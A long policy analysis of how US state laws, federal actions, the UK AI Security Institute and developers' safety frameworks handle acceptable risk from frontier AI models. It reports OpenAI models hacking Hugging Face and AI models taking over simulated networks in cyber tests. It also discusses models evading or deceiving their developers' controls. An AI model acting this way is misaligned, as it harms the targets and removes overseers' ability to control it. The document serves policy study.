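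Few models seem to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26, all from xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU presumes systemic risk but the state laws do not apply. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher, since developers often don't publish their training compute and Epoch can list only the models whose compute it can estimate. Outsiders can count compute in principle, but in practice they often have to rely on the developer's figure.

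Unlike the European Commission, the states also cannot extend their rules to a small model that turns out to be dangerous. Lawmakers considered two provisions for smaller models or developers but dropped both. An earlier version of RAISE covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. CSIS attributes this provision to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a capable and inexpensive Chinese model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general propose new rules if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk.

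When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, one of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation. According to its preamble, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and the state may then need more legislation. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first assessment due by 1 January 2027. It can only make recommendations, and Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* questions whether the legislature will follow them.

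### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic risk is the state laws' term for a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one incident. The three definitions are nearly word for word the same. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

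- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The criminal group that uses a model to write ransomware and phishing messages for attacks on small firms falls outside this wording, because the criminals choose the targets and direct the work. The model's help would be enough if they were making a nerve agent, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without human oversight.

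The group would probably also fall short of the damage threshold. If it hit a thousand firms and cost each $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well count the attacks as a thousand incidents rather than one. A developer could therefore leave this scenario out of its assessment of catastrophic risk under California law. The EU's Code of Practice would require the developer to consider large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, whether or not a human directed them.

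Much of what worried the US government about Fable 5 would probably also fall outside the state laws, because foreign intelligence officers presumably supervise their own operations.

The EU also covers harms missing from the American list, including the manipulation of large populations and violations of fundamental rights. But the state definitions are broader in one respect, because they count victims anywhere in the world, whereas a systemic risk under the AI Act must have a significant impact on the EU market.

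The laws also exclude risks from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, somewhere other than in a foundation model's output. This is a sensible baseline for marginal risk. A developer can argue that a recipe is already in a textbook, but not that a competitor's model gives out the same recipe. At least for information, this prevents the "boiling frog" problem, in which risk rises gradually because each new model is compared only with those already released.

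Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the US federal government. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an operation that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. Foreign governments may not want to adopt this exclusion. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and they do not count a fall in share prices as damage. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

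The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood. A risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer is the first to judge what that means. One company might consider a yearly chance of one in 10,000 immaterial, while another treats one in a million as material. The nuclear limits discussed earlier, by contrast, specify how often a particular event, damage to the reactor core, may happen.

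### What do the laws make developers do?

A large developer must publish a framework covering ten matters. One is how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model. The developer must follow the framework and, with each new frontier model, publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

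The differences between the states are mostly in enforcement and timing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration by large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
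| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Specific whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. For a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The AI Act allows much larger fines.

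New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This registration rule is a bit like a licence requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so officials cannot use it to judge whether the model is safe.

None of the laws sets the thresholds that developers must publish. Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a dangerous pathogen. Tests show that its new model can help with most of the steps but not all. The company can release the model without the extra safeguards and still comply with its framework. If it had set its threshold at "most of the steps", the same release would break the law. A company that commits to a strict threshold therefore takes on more legal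 risk than one that commits to a lax or vague one.

The company can also change its threshold, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently change its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the reasons a few weeks later, although the summaries it publishes with the model might reveal the change sooner. The law makes such changes public, and companies may well care about their reputation, but the law does not let an official reject a new threshold for permitting too much risk.

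According to CSIS, an earlier version of RAISE would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, but lawmakers removed that requirement. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit its Mythos model to vetted organisations. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company with the same test results might have released the model to everyone.

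California's SB 53 explicitly covers the development and internal use of AI models. The frameworks it requires must address risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The Commission may struggle to show that the AI Act applies to an internal research model that a company never put on the market.

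### What will the Illinois auditors check?

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the premises or take no copies.

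The audit covers the company rather than the model. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. In the pathogen example, an auditor could find that the company ran the tests it had promised, compared the results with its own threshold and released the model only after the right people had signed off, even if that threshold was much too high. The auditor may recommend better compliance procedures, but the law does not require an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

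A foreign regulator could still use such a report as evidence that the developer actually ran the tests behind its published results, and such evidence is currently rare. The report's usefulness will depend on how much of it is redacted, since the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the same version to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. However, the law exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

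Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires.

### Why did the states choose disclosure?

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. It summed up its principles as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how this applies to SB 53. Governments face what the Carnegie report calls an evidence dilemma, because AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers also hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state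 trusts them to design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Later laws can then draw on that evidence.

This is a good argument against writing a detailed federal or state limit on AI risk today. If nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a model will contribute to 50 deaths, a legal limit of one in a million would mostly reward companies that produced convenient estimates. But the argument supports waiting, and it gives another government no reason to accept the developer's verdict in the meantime. Singer and colleagues also treat SB 53 as unfinished. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers now works at the California office that receives the incident reports and another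 works at Anthropic, so the report reflects some inside knowledge and perhaps some inside sympathies.

So far, the states rely much more on trusting AI companies than on checking their claims. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports and summaries but has no power to test models itself. The EU's AI Office has had that power since August. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation, which is more market-minded, worries that companies will file their quarterly summaries as a formality and that useful warnings will get lost among them.

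The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The laws also count cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably did not have to report the breach to California unless it met that description. A foreign government could therefore be badly mistaken if it treated a lack of incident reports as evidence of safety.

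### What do federal officials decide?

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI models. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would override them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress passed a law overriding SB 53, a foreign agency that had built its own procedures around California's disclosures could lose access to those disclosures.

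The administration became more interested in safety after Anthropic restricted Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which future models with significant security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Such an order would have required an official to decide what counts as proof and how much risk is acceptable.

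The order that the president signed in June 2026 did not address either question. It set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government access to their models before release. Companies that take part do not need a favourable verdict to release their models.

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does much of the testing. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before public release. CSIS says the purpose is to assess capabilities and national security implications. CAISI can therefore tell other officials that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, or that its safeguards are strong, as it reportedly did for Fable 5. These findings do not settle whether the public should bear the remaining risk.

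The Commerce Department came closest to an official verdict when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them 18 days later. This showed that Washington can take a model off the market without any AI law. But the department made a security judgement about particular models, and does not seem to have measured them against a published threshold. Other developers and other governments could not tell from the decision what other models would have to achieve.

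### What does the White House accord add?

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

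The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The White House listed the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce technical controls, including controls to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

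These auditors start a year before the Illinois ones, and "monitor model safety" sounds like a broader job than checking compliance with a framework. An auditor with that job could in theory conclude that a model was too dangerous, but it is less clear what standard the auditor would use. The commitment refers to internal standards, so the companies will presumably write them. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

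The government agrees the timetable and follows progress, while the board committee reviews compliance. Under the published commitments, no official declares a model acceptable. If a company told a foreign regulator in February that it was "in compliance with the White House accord", the regulator would learn that the company had a safety team, an auditor and some internal rules, but not that Washington had approved the company's models.

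### Would the bills in Congress create an official verdict?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to CSIS, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years but relies on the same kind of safety frameworks as those laws. DLA Piper adds that the federal government would license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Officials would not approve the models themselves.

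By early December, three stronger proposals were before Congress, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. An official could block a model as too dangerous, but companies would not know in advance exactly where the limit was. If the regulator did not block a model, a foreign government would have to ask whether officials had examined it and found the risk tolerable or had not yet examined it.

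The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They could watch tests as they happened, so their data would probably be more trustworthy than a summary the developer wrote and redacted. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The government could also block models, but it would again issue official verdicts mainly on those it rejected. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

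Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the exception because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Every covered model on the American market would then have official approval, an American verdict that other governments could accept or refuse. The regulator would also have to decide how much risk to allow, a decision that the state laws, the June order and the accord leave to others. But other governments could find an approval hard to use if the regulator gave only its conclusion and not its reasons.

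## What do the UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts decide?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the world's largest government teams for testing frontier models, but it does not decide whether a model is safe enough. It measures what models can do, reports its findings to developers and ministers, and publishes some of the results. Most of its counterparts abroad do much the same, so there is usually no verdict from these institutes for a foreign government to accept.

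### What does AISI do with a model?

AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models because no law obliges companies to share them, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. AISI has often had access before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might stop providing it.

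The AI Security Institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but the institute has to ask developers for access to their models. The EU's AI Office can demand access, though its safety unit has only about 40 people.

Even AISI cannot test every model. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on factors such as training compute and how widely available they would be, but it gave no compute threshold. A large training run might attract AISI's attention, but unlike in the EU or California, it creates no duties for the developer.

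The same statement describes four main kinds of test. Automated question sets give a quick, shallow picture of what a model knows. Experts then try to draw out the model's dangerous abilities and break its safeguards. AISI also runs "human uplift" studies, which measure marginal risk by testing whether people can do more harm with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Finally, it tests how well the model works as an agent that makes plans and uses software with little supervision.

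AISI explained in its *Incident Report* (2026) that in some of these tests it gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters, to learn what they could do if misused. This is sensible, since users may find ways around the filters. But the public version may refuse to do what the tested model did, so a reader who doesn't know that filters were disabled could think the product much more dangerous than it is.

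After testing, AISI gives the developer feedback. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The developer decides what to do about them.

### Has AISI ever called a model safe?

AISI does not seem to have declared any model safe or published a pass mark. In 2024 it said that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", that its tests were not comprehensive safety assessments, and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. It described itself as a "secondary check" rather than a regulator.

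In April 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan described AISI's role in similar terms, telling Parliament that it was to build an evidence base on AI risks and inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI said it did not give out a "safe" label because the science of testing was too young and had almost no established standards. Having no label may also be a practical advantage, because developers would advertise one, and AISI would have to decide whether to refuse it to companies whose goodwill it needs for its next test.

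AISI's strongest public warning so far was about AI progress in general, not any particular model. It came in a letter that AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A minister who read the letter would have good reason to worry about the next few years but would not know which models, if any, to keep off the British market.

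### What does an AISI finding look like?

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to vetted organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

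These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

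Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulations had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also expected the model to score higher with more computing power. It limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

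The evaluation ends with advice for organisations on security updates, access controls and logging. AISI does not say at what score a model would be too dangerous, or whether Anthropic should release this one.

AISI had taken the first two of the four steps from test data to a verdict. A government that wanted to take the other two would first have to decide how to interpret 3 successes in 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if the rate were exactly 30%, someone who attacked five networks just like the simulated one would have an 83% chance of taking over at least one, assuming the attempts were independent. However, real firms may have defenders who notice the attacks.

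Some of the firms in the ransomware scenario are probably no better defended than The Last Ones, and AISI's finding suggests that Mythos Preview could do much of the difficult work of attacking them. But the criminals would still have to get into the network, perhaps by phishing, and obtain a model that Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations. The government would have to estimate how often criminals in its country would manage both, and weigh the harm against the benefit to defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix their weaknesses.

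AISI's more recent results are more alarming but just as incomplete as a basis for a decision. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and said the results did not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

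Two models had therefore beaten AISI's hardest cyber test, and this had no consequences under British law. If AISI had set a pass mark beforehand, readers would at least know whether it considered this result acceptable with good safeguards or unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

### What did MPs find missing?

A House of Commons committee examined Britain's arrangements in autumn 2026. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which came out on 18 November as HC 689, MPs praised AISI's work but noted that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They identified ten gaps:

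1. no definitions of acceptable harms or risk thresholds
2. no legal power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models
5. no evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can undo
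9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Britain could fill several of these gaps by copying the European Commission's powers or parts of the US state laws.

The first gap is harder to fill because both the EU and the states let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. If Britain itself defined acceptable risk for frontier models, it would be ahead of both.

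The committee also noticed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when a company's assessment differs from the government's, a problem that better testing would not solve. If AISI had privately concluded in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous even for vetted organisations, it could have told Anthropic and ministers, but it could not have stopped the release if Anthropic had disagreed.

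The MPs thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. If ministers took that advice, Britain might eventually issue a verdict for other states to consider. But a select committee can only make recommendations, and for now the government has AISI's evidence but no official limit to compare it with.

### Who are AISI's counterparts?

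AISI belongs to an international network that began in November 2024. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but none of them is on the list. China's absence matters most because its developers produce many of the models whose weights anyone can download.

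The members have very different legal powers. The AI Office, which does the EU's work on frontier models, is a regulator. Most of the others, like AISI and CAISI, test and advise. A test by the AI Office can lead to a fine, while the same test by AISI leads at most to a critical report and a discussion with the developer. France has its own institute, INESIA, but the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models there.

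These differences make it hard for the network to issue joint verdicts. If all ten members agreed that a model was too dangerous, the finding could support a legal case in Brussels, but AISI could do little more than publish it. The AI Office would also have to be careful about signing a joint verdict, because a developer might reasonably complain that the regulator had decided before following its own procedure.

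The network seems to have moved further away from verdicts. It started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members say they focus on strengthening the science behind evaluations.

The institutes have also tested models together. The British and American institutes began working on joint tests early on, under a memorandum of understanding. The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 the members compared models' safeguards in ten languages and found that they tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. They then tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks. The exercises mainly aimed to find out how institutes in different countries could run comparable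 tests, not to pass or fail models.

### What have the institutes agreed on?

By February 2026, the members had published eight areas of consensus, all about how to test and report. They agreed that evaluators should decide an evaluation's purpose before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and choose between measuring a model's best possible performance and its performance in ordinary use. Evaluators should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and include estimates of uncertainty. Each evaluation needs its own description, and the main findings should make sense to non-specialists. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards that work in one place may work less well in another.

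These principles would greatly help a foreign government use another institute's data. AISI already followed several of them in its evaluation of Mythos Preview. It reported the number of attempts and the token budget, separated the two kinds of test, and explained what the simulations leave out. A Japanese official could see fairly quickly which results would apply to Japanese companies and which would need another test.

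Repeating the work would be harder, because in 2024 AISI kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the results. That is a good reason, since a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. But this secrecy means that a foreign government may have to trust AISI on the very points that the network wants others to be able to check.

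The members also published five questions that they had not settled:

- Should evaluators use risk models, meaning theories of how a capability could lead to real harm?
- What should they test first when money, people and time are short?
- How much should they reveal about their methods and results?
- How flexible should templates for their reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems rather than just the models inside them?

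The network was far from discussing acceptable risk, as the question about risk models shows. A risk model connects a capability to an estimate of harm, which is the third of the four steps towards a verdict. The members had not agreed that evaluators should take that step, and they could hardly agree on how much harm to accept when some evaluations did not estimate harm.

In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice to third-party evaluators, which is to define their objectives, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, refine their attempts to draw out a model's abilities, and keep proper logs. If two institutes follow this advice, a difference between their scores is more likely to reflect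 a real difference between the models. That would reduce one of the problems CEPA worries about, that every government develops its own standards and companies face a confusing set of overlapping tests.

Three members also published papers on the questions left over from February. The network's summary mentions no such paper on risk models or report templates.

Singapore's institute recommends that testers of whole systems identify the risks of the particular system and build a realistic environment to test it in. This matters for foreign governments because a model's behaviour can depend on what a company has built around it. A bank's customer service assistant may have filters, limited tools and a human supervisor, while the same model used by a programmer may have none of these. A good result for the bank's assistant would be of little use to a country worried about the programmer's use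 of the model.

Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold details that could help someone cause harm or distort later tests, such as sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks and what they have learned about getting around safeguards. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make published results least complete where the danger is greatest. Governments may have to exchange the rest privately. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, though this does not necessarily include everything they know about a particular model.

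The French institute came closest to addressing acceptable risk. It advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. Someone who followed this advice before testing Mythos Preview would have asked the British government how many successful attacks on The Last Ones would make it act. To answer, the government would have had to choose a threshold, which is the first thing the Commons committee found missing.

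Acceptable risk is not among the network's eight areas of consensus or its five open questions, and the Seoul summary does not mention it. The members may have discussed it in private, but it would be strange for them to settle it, since most have no authority to decide it in their own countries.

### What can another government take from this work?

Suppose New Zealand, which is not in the network, wanted to know whether its banks should use GPT-6.2 Astra. It could learn from AISI that the model, without its cyber safeguards, can take over a fairly secure simulated computer network. This is valuable information that New Zealand might struggle to produce itself. Government institutes can also draw on national security information that developers lack, as CEPA notes. But there is no British verdict for New Zealand to adopt, so it would still have to find out how well the safeguards work, estimate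 the risk to its own banks and decide whether to accept that risk.

A model's continued availability in Britain does not mean that AISI has approved it, because AISI has no power to withdraw a model and publishes only some of its results. If AISI tests a model and publishes nothing, it may have found nothing worrying, or it may have found something too sensitive to publish. In either case, the developer can truthfully advertise that AISI tested its model.

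## How much risk do developers' own frameworks accept?

Governments mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so a foreign official looking for a limit would have to turn to the developers' safety frameworks, which are their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The leading frameworks describe in some detail what a dangerous model could do, but they don't give the probability of disaster that the company would tolerate. Anthropic and OpenAI have also left themselves room to accept more risk if their competitors do.

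### What did companies promise in Seoul?

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies, none of them Chinese, had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

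METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
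| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. Five companies don't commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, so a test result below a threshold is less reassuring.

The count records only whether an element is present, so a firm promise to stop and a vague one both score as a condition for halting. METR also counted an older version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced with one that makes its commitments to delay depend partly on competitors. The figures for halting therefore probably make the situation at the end of 2026 look a little better than it is.

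### Which abilities trigger action?

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, still seems to be in force, but Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are based on the passages that METR reproduced in December 2025.

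| Domain | Company and threshold | Ability that triggers action | Compared with | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic, lower | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls and security |
| | Anthropic, higher | Replaces the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Extend these protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat |
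| | OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering process without human help | Not stated | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
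| | Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | Security and deployment safeguards |
| | Meta | "Uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario, such as small, low-skilled groups mastering complex laboratory work | What is possible without the model | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| | Microsoft, High | Gives experts meaningful help with a novel threat, or people of medium skill with a known one | Not stated | Safeguards matched to the risk level |
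| Cyberattacks | Anthropic | No threshold in this policy | | |
| | OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Existing bottlenecks | Security controls, and safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems on its own, or carries out novel attacks from a general instruction | Not stated | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
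| Automated AI research | Anthropic | Replaces all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress | Progress without significant AI help | More ambitious security work, comprehensive logging, alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report |
| | OpenAI, High | Helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Security controls |
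| | OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |

Google DeepMind and Microsoft also cover cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta covers cyberattacks but not automated research, according to METR's list of the threats in each framework.

The most surprising gap is the lack of a cyber threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company restricted Mythos largely over fears about hacking. Anthropic does test its models' cyber abilities and add safeguards, and it may set a limit in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for legal requirements. But a government that read only the Responsible Scaling Policy would not learn what level of hacking ability would lead Anthropic to hold a model back.

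The companies' thresholds also address misuse by different people. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, while Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model could greatly help such a team without being able to guide a novice through basic laboratory work, or the other way round.

Most of the stated baselines are fixed in time, so a comparison with the tools of 2021 does not get easier to pass as AI improves. If a model gives novices dangerous help that nobody could get in 2021, it meets OpenAI's High threshold even if other models give the same help. Meta's word "uniquely" leaves more room for argument, because the company could perhaps say that a model with many equally capable rivals does not uniquely enable anything.

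### How bad does the harm have to be?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs into hundreds of billions of dollars. The state laws set much lower thresholds for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion in property damage would be far above the states' threshold but well below OpenAI's.

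OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety measures cover lesser harms. Under this definition, the framework's strictest promises are not primarily about preventing a $50 billion cyberattack, but that does not mean OpenAI is willing to accept one.

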